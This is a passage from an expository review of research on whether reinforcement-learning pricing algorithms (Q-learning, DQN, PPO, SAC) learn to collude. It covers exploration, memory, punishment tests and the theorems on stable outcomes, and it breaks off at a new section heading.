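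*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) developed this into a theory. It analysed two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma who had no memory and so could not punish each other. Agents that explore at a constant rate forever do not end up cooperating, but if exploration fades too quickly after the high price starts to look better, they may never learn to compete.

The two-price example shows how quickly exploration must decline to keep sellers at the high price. Suppose both sellers have settled on the high price, with estimates of 0.3375 for high and 0.241 for low, and α is now 0.15. A seller has to undercut nine times before its estimate for the low price exceeds its estimate for the high price. It can expect to make ε/(2β) more random undercuts. If ε has fallen to 1 percent, that is 5 undercuts when β is 0.001 and 50 when β is 0.0001. The seller will therefore probably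 stay at the high price if its exploration declines at the faster rate and leave it at the slower rate.

Abada and colleagues then simulated a market where sellers with one period of memory choose quantities. They set the exploration rate at the end of learning to 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, and the agents cooperated less the more they explored. They also tried three other kinds of learner, including Exp3, which den Boer and colleagues had already matched against Q-learning, and an actor-critic algorithm, in which one neural network chooses actions while a second estimates how good they are. The apparent collusion disappeared, and the actor-critic algorithm consistently earned more than the Q-learners it faced. Abada and colleagues concluded that more sophisticated algorithms may sometimes solve the problem. They also suggested that a manager who picks an overly simple algorithm might be colluding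 by doing so.

The algorithms in these comparisons differ in design as well as sophistication. Abada and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives adjust the probability of each action directly, whereas a Q-learner estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. This difference may matter more than any difference in ability. Exp3 also has no memory, so it is hard to call it the more capable learner in every respect.

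### Learning from prices nobody charged

A Q-learner needs to explore only because it updates its estimate for just the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes removed this limitation by having their agents calculate, after each period, what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and update all of those estimates together.

In the two-price example, this change makes the trap impossible. The low price earns more whatever the rival charges, and its estimate starts higher. When a seller updates both entries every period, its estimate for the low price stays higher, so an accident like the one in period 3 has no effect.

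The seller needs to know something about demand to calculate a profit it never earned, but researchers disagree about how much. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, reports that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found substantially less collusion when agents knew only that lower prices sell more. Calvano and colleagues point out that these agents were also instructed to expect competitive behaviour from their rivals, which makes collusion harder to learn. The agents still colluded in settings where real threats were possible. Counterfactual learning therefore seems to correct mutual error without ruling out collusion.

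Banchio and Mantegazza explained why agents that update one entry at a time make the same mistake at the same time. They studied Q-learners without memory in a prisoner's dilemma and approximated their learning with continuous-time equations. An agent updates its estimate for defecting more quickly than its estimate for cooperating, and the two estimates can become equal and then change together. Both agents then alternate between cooperating and defecting, and their errors stay correlated because they explore too rarely to break the correlation. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They derived a threshold for exploration above which it cannot happen, and proved that updating every entry at once prevents it.

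### A rival that prices at random cannot punish

More exploration looks good for buyers so far, but the experiments that support this view change two things at once. An agent that explores more learns more about undercutting, and it also sets its own prices more randomly. If your rival picks its next price at random, your price today has no effect on that choice. Undercutting then doesn't reduce your later profits, and even careful experimenting can't teach you to expect punishment.

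Den Boer and colleagues proved that when the exploration rate ε is close enough to 1, the only equilibrium is for both agents to charge the best price against a random rival, about 1.58 in the standard game, whatever happened in the last period. In their two-price game with a discount factor of 0.95, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium once ε falls below 52 percent, while win-stay lose-shift requires ε to fall below 29 percent. The behavior of simulated agents matched these thresholds. When ε decays at rate β = 0.0001, it falls below 29 percent after about 12,300 periods, and almost no pairs played win-stay lose-shift before then.

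A fall in price under heavy exploration doesn't show that the earlier high price was a mistake. In Abada and colleagues' simulations with a final exploration rate of 10 percent, the agents had more chances to discover undercutting, but each also faced a rival that chose at random one time in ten.

To separate the two effects, agents need to explore for longer and then stop. Den Boer and colleagues ran this comparison by changing β:

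| β | Period when win-stay lose-shift becomes an equilibrium | Runs ending in a collusive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |

Longer exploration led to far more collusion, which leveled off at just over half the runs. The collusive outcomes were real equilibria with punishments. But with the exploration rate ε fixed at 10 percent throughout, collusion was much less common than in the baseline, even though win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium at that rate. Noise can therefore prevent agents from learning a threat that would work if they learned it.

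### How likely is lock-in?

Most of these results come from simulations, so they don't show what must happen in other markets. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved a result for any number of sellers and any finite list of prices. Their Q-learners remember one period, explore for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest estimated value. They explore by softmax, which gives prices with higher estimated values a higher probability of being chosen. Even when every entry in the Q-table starts at zero, the sellers lock in a supracompetitive price with positive probability, and the proof gives an explicit lower bound on that probability.

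The bound comes from the case where every seller happens to charge the same high price throughout exploration. None of them undercuts, so none learns that undercutting pays. With two sellers and 15 prices, the chance of even the first such period is 1 in 225, so the bound shows that lock-in is possible but not that it is common. The same argument works for the competitive price. As in the worked example, chance events during exploration determine the outcome. Chica and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 result by Bertrand and colleagues, who studied a Q-learner playing against itself, with one table shared by both players. They proved that it can learn win-stay lose-shift if its initial estimates are optimistic.

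Over a very long run, vanishing exploration can favour competition. Dolgopolov proved in 2024 that when memoryless Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma explore uniformly at random, and ever more rarely, mutual defection is the only outcome that remains stable. This may be because, as in the table above, one seller's undercut is enough to end the high price, but both sellers must experiment in the same period to restore it. At an exploration rate of 1 percent, a lone experiment occurs about once in 100 periods and a joint one about once in 40,000. With a lower learning rate, the high price survives isolated undercuts, so an actual market may take impractically long to reach mutual defection.

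### Identical rules without any randomness

The opposite extreme is an agent that never chooses at random. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies bandit algorithms, which have no states and track only the average profit of each action. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma but have no information that a rival exists. Two copies of a deterministic algorithm, such as the UCB rule from the last section, always end up at the high price. Two algorithms whose randomness fades sometimes end up there, and two that stay random forever, such as ε-greedy with a constant ε, never do in the long run.

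The explanation is how often the rival happens to match an agent's action in the same period, which Douglas and colleagues call synchronicity. Perfect matching produces the mutual error described in the last section. If the rival's choices are unrelated to the agent's, the low price looks better. With the profits used here, and if the rival matches both prices equally often, the high price looks better once the rival matches more than 69 percent of the time.

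Two identical sellers can match each other's prices exactly without any contact. If the sellers in the worked example had never explored, two more periods at the low price would have reduced their estimate for that price to 0.2274, just below the 0.2278 they started with for the high price. Both would have switched to the high price in the same period and stayed there.

This is evidence against the idea that better algorithms protect buyers. Bandit algorithms are usually judged by how well they perform on their own in a fixed environment. By that standard, rules that stop wasting periods on bad prices do better in the long run than permanently random ones, but copies of these better rules can collude. Giving sellers different algorithms may help, as Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets showed, but Douglas and colleagues found that a small difference, such as randomness in how UCB breaks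 ties, may not be enough.

Sellers that estimate a demand curve can have a related problem. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), each firm first tries random prices, then repeatedly fits a demand curve to its own prices and sales, ignoring its rivals, and charges the price that looks best. If the early prices fall within a region where the firms' prices are similar, all the final prices are above the competitive level. Ignoring rivals can make buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are. When prices rise together, a seller loses few customers, and it may wrongly infer that it would lose few by raising its price alone. In this setting, the range of the early prices matters as well as their number.

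### Would anyone wait this long?

Even where exploration does produce collusion, it may take too long to matter to a firm. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that at a discount factor of 0.95, everything after period 165 contributes less than 0.1 percent of a firm's total discounted profit. On average, a Q-learner with Calvano and colleagues' settings chooses at random in more than 164 of the first 165 periods, so its profit over that time depends mainly on which prices the researcher lets it choose from. Calvano and colleagues' 15 prices average 1.70, so random pricing earns each seller 0.280 per period, well above the competitive profit of 0.223. If the prices were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn only 0.172.

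In the published version of their paper, den Boer and colleagues add that the sellers must adopt the same algorithm, start it at the same time and give it the same settings and prices. They think this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

The objection explains well why a firm would not install this algorithm, but it offers buyers less reassurance. A discount factor of 0.95 implies extreme impatience if a period lasts ten minutes, and at 0.999975 the firm's relevant horizon exceeds 400,000 periods. Q-learning colludes less as the discount factor gets very close to 1, so patience alone doesn't solve the problem. But both problems come from slow learning, which a more capable algorithm could overcome.

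### What happens when firms choose how much to explore

In all these experiments the researcher sets the exploration rate. A firm would choose its own, and would do so to increase its profit rather than to keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) models this choice as a game between the designers of two Q-learners. Fading exploration is not a best response, so a designer whose rival uses it would do better with something else. The game has a single symmetric equilibrium in fixed settings, where prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level.

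Conjeaud also lets each firm choose a constant exploration rate for its Q-learner, which has no memory. The agents go through phases of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, with phases in between where only one cooperates. An agent that explores more discovers sooner that undercutting pays, and it can exploit a slower rival until the rival discovers this too. Each firm therefore has a reason to explore more than would be best for the two together, which lowers prices. In every equilibrium, however, both firms still earn more than the competitive profit.

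Conjeaud's result seems to conflict with Douglas and colleagues' finding that permanently random agents never collude in the long run. The results probably differ because the agents treat old evidence differently. Douglas and colleagues' bandits average over their whole history, so what they learn about undercutting accumulates. A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate gradually discards old evidence and can make the same mistake again. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) also finds that agents can cooperate when exploration and learning never stop. Its agents never settle on one pair of strategies, and cooperation comes from the relative stability of the cooperative equilibrium.

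A more capable agent could learn the same amount from fewer, better-chosen price experiments. It would find a profitable undercut sooner, and its more predictable behavior would make its punishments easier for a rival to learn. For sellers that cannot remember past prices or do not value future profit, only the faster discovery of undercuts matters, so better exploration should lower prices unless identical sellers synchronize their experiments. For patient sellers with memory, the closest available evidence is den Boer and colleagues' comparison, in which agents that learned more before exploration ended colluded more often.

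## Deep reinforcement learning: faster learning, mixed prices

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners took 850,000 periods on average to settle, and in 2020 the same economists speculated that more sophisticated algorithms might learn to collude sooner. Researchers can test this with deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the Q-learner's table with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. These algorithms do learn in fewer periods, but some studies find that they end up near the competitive price and others find that they end up close to the monopoly price.

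### What changes when a network replaces the table

When a Q-learner charges 1.66 and earns a good profit, it corrects one of the 3,375 entries in its table. It learns nothing about charging 1.70, or about charging 1.66 after a slightly different rival price. A network calculates all its estimates from the same weights, so correcting one estimate also shifts many others. The network in Hettich (2021), *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning*, had 1,647 weights with two sellers and 1,679 with three, while the table grows from 3,375 entries to 50,625.

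Shared weights can also make a network generalize wrongly. If high prices were profitable in the situations an agent has encountered, the network may also output high prices in situations it has not encountered, including just after a rival undercuts it. The agent then keeps its price high without having learned to punish the rival.

A table also treats the prices 1.66 and 1.70 as unrelated labels, whereas some networks can output any price in a range. Some algorithms learn where experimenting is useful, while a Q-learner experiments equally often in every situation.

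Some deep pricing agents also have a different objective. Hettich's agents maximised average profit per period, because discounted profit is not a well-defined target for a network in a game without an end. Discounting also gives absurd results when periods are short. With a discount factor of 0.99 per half hour, a profit one year away is worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of the same profit today. An agent that maximises average profit in effect gives future profit the same weight as present profit, so discounting cannot stop it from colluding.

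### DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic

A deep Q-network (DQN) is the deep learning method closest to Q-learning. It chooses prices in the same way but uses a neural network to estimate their value. The agent stores recent periods in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so that a single run of unusual prices does not dominate training. It also calculates its learning targets with an older copy of the network, so the targets don't change with every update. In a market, the buffer can include periods from before the rival changed its behavior. Hettich found that with a small buffer, the targets changed too fast for the agents to learn each other's strategy, and prices stayed near the competitive level. A very large buffer made the agents slow to adapt.

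Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the agent's behaviour directly. Its network turns the last prices into probabilities for the next price. The agent draws its price at random from these probabilities, so it needs no separate rule for experimenting. After playing for a while, it makes the prices that did better than expected more likely, then collects new data with the updated network. A limit on the size of each update prevents sudden changes in behaviour.

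In soft actor-critic (SAC), the critic network estimates long-run profit, and the actor network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve from which the agent draws its price. The actor learns to maximise the average of

q(s, p) − α log σ(p | s)

Here q(s, p) is the critic's estimate for charging p after last period's prices s, and σ(p | s) is the probability density the actor gives to p. The second term is larger on average when the actor spreads its choices more widely, so it rewards experimenting. The algorithm raises α when the actor is less random than a preset target and lowers it when more random. The target applies to the average over all situations, so the actor can experiment a lot where the best price is unclear and very little where it is clear.

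PPO is an on-policy algorithm, which means it evaluates its current behaviour using fresh data. Q-learning, DQN and SAC are off-policy, so they can learn about one way of behaving from data produced by another. DQN and SAC use this to train repeatedly on data from old periods. The distinction also affects how an agent accounts for its own experiments. A Q-learner that experiments in one period out of ten values today's price as if it would never experiment again, whereas a PPO agent's estimates include the profit it will lose through its own random choices.

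### DQN in the standard duopoly

Hettich's two DQN sellers first cut prices, since undercutting is the best reply to a rival that is still experimenting. Prices began to rise after about 20,000 periods, and Δ averaged 0.63 over the last 5,000 of 100,000 periods. Hettich's own Q-learners reached 0.67, but they had a million periods to learn. At 30 price changes an hour, the most Amazon's software then allowed, 20,000 periods take four weeks and 100,000 take twenty. That is still long for a marketplace where, according to a figure Hettich cites, the average product lasted 15 to 30 days.

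When Hettich forced one agent to undercut, the other cut its price too, and prices returned almost to their old level within five periods. The Q-learning audits showed that agents can pass this test without being in a collusive equilibrium.

With three sellers Δ fell to 0.30, and with seven or more the collusion disappeared. Larger networks and five times as much training made no significant difference. Hettich then changed only what the sellers saw, replacing the list of individual prices with their average, minimum and maximum. Δ rose from 0.30 to 0.57 with three sellers and from under 0.20 to 0.36 with four. The sellers had therefore been competing at least partly because they could not learn to collude.

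Hettich also matched one DQN agent with one Q-learner for 100,000 periods. The DQN agent undercut its slower-learning rival, which benefited buyers, and earned more than it would have under shared monopoly, while the Q-learner earned roughly the competitive profit. On Hettich's exploration schedule, a Q-learner makes only about 12,000 random choices in that time, fewer than four for each entry in its table. When Hettich extended the run to a million periods, the Q-learner caught up and both agents settled at the usual collusive level, ending the benefit to buyers.

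### Comparing four algorithms

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested Q-learning, DQN, SAC and two versions of PPO in three markets, running each fifty times against a copy of itself. In the standard duopoly, Δ averaged 0.65 for Q-learning, 0.29 for SAC, 0.07 for DQN, 0.07 for PPO with fifteen prices and −0.01 for PPO with continuous prices. They concluded that on-policy algorithms collude less, and suggested that PPO's built-in exploration helps it escape poor strategies.

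Their figures for how often each algorithm colludes are harder to interpret. They count a run as collusive if the two prices stay close together and average more than about 1.495, which is 5 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. By this rule, DQN colluded in 62 percent of runs, even though its average profit was close to the competitive level. PPO with continuous prices colluded in 24 percent, but its prices varied around the competitive level with a standard deviation of 8 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so about that many runs could exceed the threshold by chance.

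In the other two markets, the competitive benchmark is doubtful. In one, two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to supply, and each chooses among fifteen prices from 0 to 1. If both charge the lowest positive price, 1/14, neither can gain by changing its price, because a cut to zero would earn nothing and a higher price would sell nothing. This is a competitive equilibrium of the game the agents played, and its Δ is 0.27. PPO "colluded" in every run of this game, but its average Δ was also 0.27.

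The third market limits each seller to 60 percent of the maximum demand. If both charge 2/14, each earns 0.061. A seller that cut its price to 1/14 would earn 0.043, because it could not serve all the extra buyers, and one that raised its price to 3/14 would earn 0.040. So this too is an equilibrium of the game played once, with a Δ of 0.49. DQN and PPO with fifteen prices both averaged a Δ of 0.48, and Deng and colleagues counted all their runs as collusive. Q-learning's 0.88 is well above what competition explains, so Q-learning still differs from the deep algorithms, but these results don't support the claim that all of them collude in this market.

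### A direct test of the conjecture

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, by Kevin Michael Frick, uses SAC sellers in the standard duopoly to test whether a more sophisticated algorithm colludes sooner. Prices fell towards the competitive level, then rose. After 50,000 periods, Δ averaged about 0.30 over 100 runs and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60.

If sellers change prices every hour, as German petrol stations do on average, 50,000 periods last 5.7 years. That is far shorter than the 114 years needed for the roughly one million periods that Frick attributes to Q-learning, but longer than the roughly two years within which margins rose at the petrol stations. If sellers change prices every ten minutes, 50,000 periods last a little under a year.

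The SAC agents also had a lower average Δ than Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, which reached 0.85. Two sellers choosing at random from Frick's price range would score 0.40 or more, which is above the SAC average. The experiment therefore supports the conjecture about speed, but gives no evidence that better algorithms reach higher prices.

Frick then ran the forced-undercut test, tracking profits for 100 periods. The undercut was unprofitable in 36 percent of tests. The abstract describes this as 36 percent of simulations, but Frick tested each of the two agents in every run, and in a collusive equilibrium, undercutting must be unprofitable for both. The share of runs that pass both tests could be at most 36 percent, and would be about 13 percent if the two results in a run were independent.

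Punishment does not explain all of these unprofitable undercuts. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41 percent of undercuts were already unprofitable, because an agent that charges nearly the best price has little to gain by changing it. The share fell to 29 percent at 30,000 periods, then rose to 36 percent. Runs that passed the test tended to have higher profits, but the correlation was only 0.20.

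The median gain from undercutting was 0.003 percent and the mean was 0.06 percent. Gains this small are weak evidence that the agents were almost in equilibrium, because each figure spreads the result of one undercut over 100 periods, and prices were not very high to begin with. At a Δ of 0.30, both sellers charge about 1.56. If one cut its price to 1.51 and the other never reacted, the undercutter would earn about 1 percent more for one period, or 0.01 percent more averaged over 100, so the test would find a gain of this size even with no punishment.

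Frick also repeated the undercut for five periods, and 83 percent of the deviations that had been unprofitable stayed unprofitable. Undercutting therefore remained unprofitable in about 30 percent of all tests, and a full search for the most profitable way to deviate could lower that share further.

A footnote in the same paper reports that PPO sellers reached a Δ above 0.80 in around 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices, but charged high prices regardless of what the rival did. They reached this mutual error ten times sooner than SAC sellers reached partial collusion. Frick attributes the error to on-policy algorithms' weakness at generalising to new situations, whereas Deng and colleagues credit on-policy learning for PPO's competitive prices in the same duopoly.

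### Markets with a last day

Airline seats, hotel rooms and fresh food lose their value on a known date. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) models two airlines that each sell a limited stock of seats over 20 periods, after which a new flight begins. Neither airline can punish an undercut in the last period, so both should undercut then. A threat in the second-to-last period to punish undercutting is therefore empty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. This argument, known as backward induction, implies that the airlines should compete throughout.

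The DQN sellers raised their prices together early in each flight's sales period and undercut each other only near the end. An agent that could reason backward from the last period to the first would compete from the start. Better planning should therefore help buyers here, unless the agents can remember earlier flights and punish undercutting on the next one.

PPO colluded more than DQN in this market and learned to do so much faster. It reached a Δ of 0.43 in 1,000 flights (20,000 periods), while DQN reached 0.23 in 50,000 flights (a million periods). DQN's punishment for undercutting was weak, since an agent forced to undercut early in a flight broke even overall. *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) also found PPO more profitable than DQN in markets with three and five sellers. Both algorithms' prices averaged above the monopoly level in those markets,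 but the study repeated each setting only five times.

### What the networks have learned

It is hard to tell why a neural network sets a high price, because its strategy is spread over its weights. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, made the strategy readable by restricting what DQN sellers could see and do. Each agent observed its own price level, its rival's, the direction of the rival's recent price change and how long that change had lasted. It chose one of six moves, from a large cut below the rival's price to a rise of three steps above it. Over 100 runs the average price was 1.646, 11.75 percent above the competitive price and 38 percent of the way from there to the monopoly price.

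Banerjee then moved the rival's price up or down by two steps, or 0.157, and held it there for five periods. The agents lowered their own price by 0.057 after a cut and raised it by 0.099 after a rise, which Banerjee interprets as punishing cuts and accommodating rises. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learners cut their prices even when the rival raised its own, which makes less commercial sense than following the rival upwards.

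The agents' response to price cuts is too small to show punishment. With the rival's price starting at 1.646, a seller that charged its most profitable reply each period would lower its price by about 0.068 after the same cut, more than these agents did. Banerjee's separate test gives stronger evidence of punishment, because a forced three-step cut from a high price was unprofitable once the later responses were counted.

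*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) builds this correction into the forced-undercut test by subtracting the response of a seller that always replies with its most profitable price. In the paper's experiment with Q-learning sellers, that ordinary response accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment when the rival could see the cut.

Frick's SAC agents come closer to posing a real threat against undercutting. In the runs that passed the undercutting test, the rival answered with a low price, and both agents then raised their prices in small matching steps. In one run that Frick examined in detail, prices recovered after a small undercut but stayed near the competitive level after a large one. Most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learners showed no lasting punishment of this kind.

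### Speed, frequency and level

The table covers only the standard duopoly. For Deng and colleagues, the speed column gives the length of each run, so the agents may have settled before the run ended.

| Algorithm and study | Speed (periods) | Frequency | Level (mean Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Calvano and colleagues | 850,000 to settle | about half of runs in equilibrium, by their own test | 0.85 |
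| Q-learning, Deng and colleagues | 2,000,000 | 52% collusive, 48% with unequal prices | 0.65 |
| DQN, Hettich | prices rise after 20,000; run of 100,000 | not reported | 0.63 |
| DQN, Deng and colleagues | 200,000 | 62% collusive | 0.07 |
| PPO, continuous prices, Deng and colleagues | 200,000 | 24% collusive | −0.01 |
| PPO, fifteen prices, Deng and colleagues | 200,000 | 60% collusive | 0.07 |
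| PPO, Frick | about 5,000 | not reported; no punishment | above 0.80 |
| SAC, Deng and colleagues | 200,000 | 80% collusive | 0.29 |
| SAC, Frick | 50,000 | 36% of undercuts unprofitable | 0.30 |

The deep algorithms consistently learn in fewer periods than Q-learning, but their prices are not consistently higher or lower. SAC's prices end at about the same level in both studies, whereas DQN and PPO each price near the top of the range in one study and at the bottom in another. Algorithms that collude more often also do not always reach a higher average Δ. In Deng and colleagues' study, SAC colludes in more runs than Q-learning, but its average Δ is less than half as high.

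Ranking agents by sophistication cannot predict their prices, partly because each upgrade changes several components of capability at once. Generalising across situations can help an agent learn a punishment from less experience, but it can also lead the agent to charge high prices in every situation. Better exploration makes it easier to find a profitable undercut, while perfect patience makes undercutting less attractive.

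The learning rule can also matter more than the network. Arslan and colleagues trained a small language model to set prices with an on-policy method, and the model did not reach a collusive outcome. The same method didn't reach one with a simple table either, but Q-learning with that table did. PPO also moved to the competitive price in 2026 experiments in Munich (see the section on language models). But Frick's PPO sellers show that on-policy learning doesn't guarantee low prices.

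The two DQN results probably differ because the researchers set up the algorithm differently. Deng and colleagues held one seller at the competitive price and chose the settings that brought the other to that price fastest. Hettich tried various learning rates and buffer sizes and kept a combination that earned about as much as Q-learning. Hettich's learning rate was ten times higher, and Friedrich and colleagues found that both algorithms they tested competed more at lower learning rates. Hettich's agents also maximised average profit, while those of Deng and colleagues discounted the future. A firm would tune its software for profit, so its DQN agent would be more likely to resemble Hettich's.

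## Memory of past play

Most of the sellers in the last two sections could see only last period's prices. Sellers who cannot see any past prices cannot punish an undercut, so the competitive price is the only equilibrium of the standard pricing game. A longer memory would seem to allow more collusion, because it lets sellers punish for longer.

### What a punishment needs to remember

As in the section on mutual error, one period at the competitive price of 1.47 is too mild a punishment to protect the monopoly price of 1.92 when the discount factor is 0.5. It costs an undercutter 0.057 in present value, less than the 0.074 gained by undercutting. A second period of punishment would add 0.029 to the cost and make undercutting unprofitable. But in that second period, the sellers need to know about an undercut two periods earlier.

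A two-period memory solves the problem directly, but sellers with a one-period memory can also solve it by using prices to track the stage of the punishment. After an undercut, both charge 1.47. After a period at 1.47, both charge 1.51, and after a period at 1.51, both return to 1.92. Each seller can work out its next price from last period's prices alone. The punishment now costs the undercutter 0.082 in present value, which is still more than the 0.074 gain, and undercutting during the punishment only restarts it.

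Bounded recall is a limit on how many past periods a strategy can depend on. Chica and colleagues report that Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian proved in 2009 that the folk theorem still holds when strategies depend only on the previous period. That proof assumes infinitely many possible actions, so players can use small differences between actions as markers of earlier play. In 2016 the same economists proved a bounded-memory version for finite sets of actions. Calvano and colleagues cite both results to argue that their agents' one-period memory may not limit collusion much, since a wide choice of prices can substitute for a long memory.

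For patient sellers with many prices to choose from, going from no memory to one period of memory matters far more than any later increase. Longer memory adds most when sellers are impatient or have few prices. These points are about which outcomes can last, but a longer memory might also change which of those outcomes learners reach.

### Learners that test their beliefs

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, studied this second effect mathematically. Their agents are far more sophisticated than Q-learners. Each one knows the payoffs of the game and holds an explicit belief about how likely its rivals are to choose each action after each recent history. Learning takes place in long blocks called epochs, each with four steps:

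1. All agents play the game many times with fixed strategies and record what they observe of their rivals' actions.
2. Each agent decides at random whether to run a statistical test of its belief against these observations.
3. If the test rejects the belief, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V).
4. Each agent adopts a strategy that is close to the most profitable one against its belief.

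In the third step, V is the discounted profit the agent expects, f is a positive function that increases with V, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. Because ξ is below 1, a higher V lowers the probability, so agents explore less when they expect more profit.

The difference can be very large. In the standard duopoly with a discount factor of 0.95, V is 4.46 at the competitive price and 6.75 at the monopoly price. If f(V) = V and ξ = 0.1, a seller at the competitive price whose belief passes the test abandons that belief about once in 29,000 tests. A seller at the monopoly price does so about once in 5.6 million tests, or about 200 times less often. With ξ = 0.01, it does so about 38,000 times less often.

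When ξ is tiny, play stays at one equilibrium for a very long time before something disturbs it. An outcome is stochastically stable if its share of all epochs doesn't shrink to zero as ξ does. So the competitive price can be an equilibrium without being stochastically stable, if the agents leave it much sooner than they leave some other outcome. Similarly, *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* argues that the social cost of collusion depends both on whether collusive strategies exist and on how well they withstand constant noise.

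### Why the least satisfied player decides

A single agent can end an equilibrium in Wang and Wu's model. If it draws a suitable new belief, its new strategy no longer matches what the others expect, and its own belief is wrong too. The agents that run the test then reject their beliefs and draw new ones, and play can move to any other equilibrium. The agent with the lowest expected profit is most likely to start this because it explores the most. As ξ shrinks, the others' exploration becomes negligible by comparison, so how long an outcome lasts depends only on the agent with the lowest expected profit.

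In the unequal arrangement from the section on mutual error, one seller averages 0.345 per period and the other 0.283. If both sellers instead charge 1.70, each earns 0.304. The unequal arrangement has the higher joint profit, but the equal one lasts longer because each seller earns more than the worse-off seller does in the unequal one. The monopoly price lasts longer than both, since it gives each seller 0.337.

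Choosing whatever is best for the worst-off player doesn't ensure fairness to buyers, because buyers are not players. They don't hold beliefs or explore, so their losses can't disturb the outcome.

A firm can also shift the result in its own favour by giving its agent an f with lower values. The agent then explores more at any given profit, and the outcomes that last are the ones that are more profitable for it.

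### Three theorems and their conditions

Wang and Wu formalize this argument in their first theorem, which shows that the stochastically stable outcomes are approximate equilibria in which the agents' beliefs are nearly correct and, among these, the ones that maximize the lowest f(V) of any player. The theorem requires that the agents' observations be informative enough to tell different rival strategies apart, and that test errors become rare even faster than exploration does.

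The second theorem is that lengthening recall by one period never lowers the worst-off player's expected profit in the stable outcomes, if the game and the learning parameters stay the same. Agents with the longer recall can ignore the oldest period, so every earlier equilibrium is still available, and adding more equilibria can't make the best one worse. The increase in profit can be zero, and may well be if markers already make the shorter memory sufficient.

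The third theorem applies this to repeated Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. When four conditions hold, there are learning parameters for which every stable outcome is collusive. Some combination of quantities must give every firm more profit than the competitive equilibrium does. Firms must be patient enough. Errors in observing each other's quantities must rarely be large enough to hide a deviation. Firms must also remember enough past play for a punishment to cost more than a deviation gains. If the firms are also identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest level they can reach by producing equal amounts.

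The required memory can be short. By the same kind of calculation, two very patient sellers in the standard pricing game need to remember one period. Four sellers need to remember two, because a seller gains 0.154 by undercutting and loses 0.120 in each period of punishment.

Wang and Wu's index counts a stable outcome as "collusive" if the lowest profit among the firms is higher than it would be under competition. When firms differ, a small firm could gain at a larger one's expense and make the index positive, so the theorem doesn't prove that buyers pay more in every such market. It does show that identical firms all earn more than under competition.

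The more serious limitation is that learning may take too long. Stochastic stability describes long-run behavior, and the agents find new beliefs by drawing them at random. With 15 prices and one-period recall, a seller must form an expectation for each of 225 possible histories. Even if each belief names only a single price per history, there are 15²²⁵ possible beliefs, a number with 265 digits. With two-period recall, the number has almost 60,000 digits. Unless agents draw plausible beliefs far more often than implausible ones, no market will exist long enough to reach the behavior the theorem predicts. Wang and Wu acknowledge that the growing number of histories limits their method, which also requires firms to know the game, coordinate their epochs and repeatedly restart from a blank history.

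### One bit of the right kind

The content of a memory can matter more than its length. Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, analysed two actor-critic learners in a Cournot market where the price has a random component. Each firm's strategy moves gradually towards its estimated best reply, with some noise for exploration. As the steps get smaller, the strategies follow a differential equation:

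dρ/dt = B(ρ) − ρ

where ρ is the firms' current strategies and B(ρ) is the best replies to them. Possnig proved that if small disturbances to an equilibrium die out under this equation, the learners settle on it with positive probability. If small disturbances grow, they never settle there.

Firms without memory always learn the competitive quantities in this market. Possnig gave them a single bit of memory and compared two ways of using it. In one version, the bit records whether last period's price was above or below a fixed cutoff. Firms can still learn the competitive outcome, and it is the only symmetric equilibrium in the class of markets Possnig studied. Because the firms see a noisy price only as "high" or "low", they cannot use the marker prices that helped the sellers described above.

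In the other version, the bit records whether the firms are in a cooperative phase or a punishment phase, and it changes whenever the price is low. During cooperation both firms produce little, so a low price suggests that one of them produced too much, and both move to punishment. During punishment both produce a lot, so a low price suggests that both are carrying out the punishment, and they return to cooperation. If the price is high, the punishment continues. The bit can carry information from much earlier periods because its new value depends on its old one.

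With this second bit, a firm that produces a little more today also changes the chance of switching phase. A rival's best reply to a small change can then be larger than the change itself, in which case disturbances grow and the firms never learn the competitive outcome. For some markets and sufficiently patient firms, a collusive equilibrium also exists, and firms can learn it if it passes the same stability test. Possnig's learners use a bit chosen by whoever sets up the algorithms, and both firms must observe the same one. The result is therefore better evidence about the risk from designers' choices than about what an agent would discover by itself.

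### Experiments that change the length of memory

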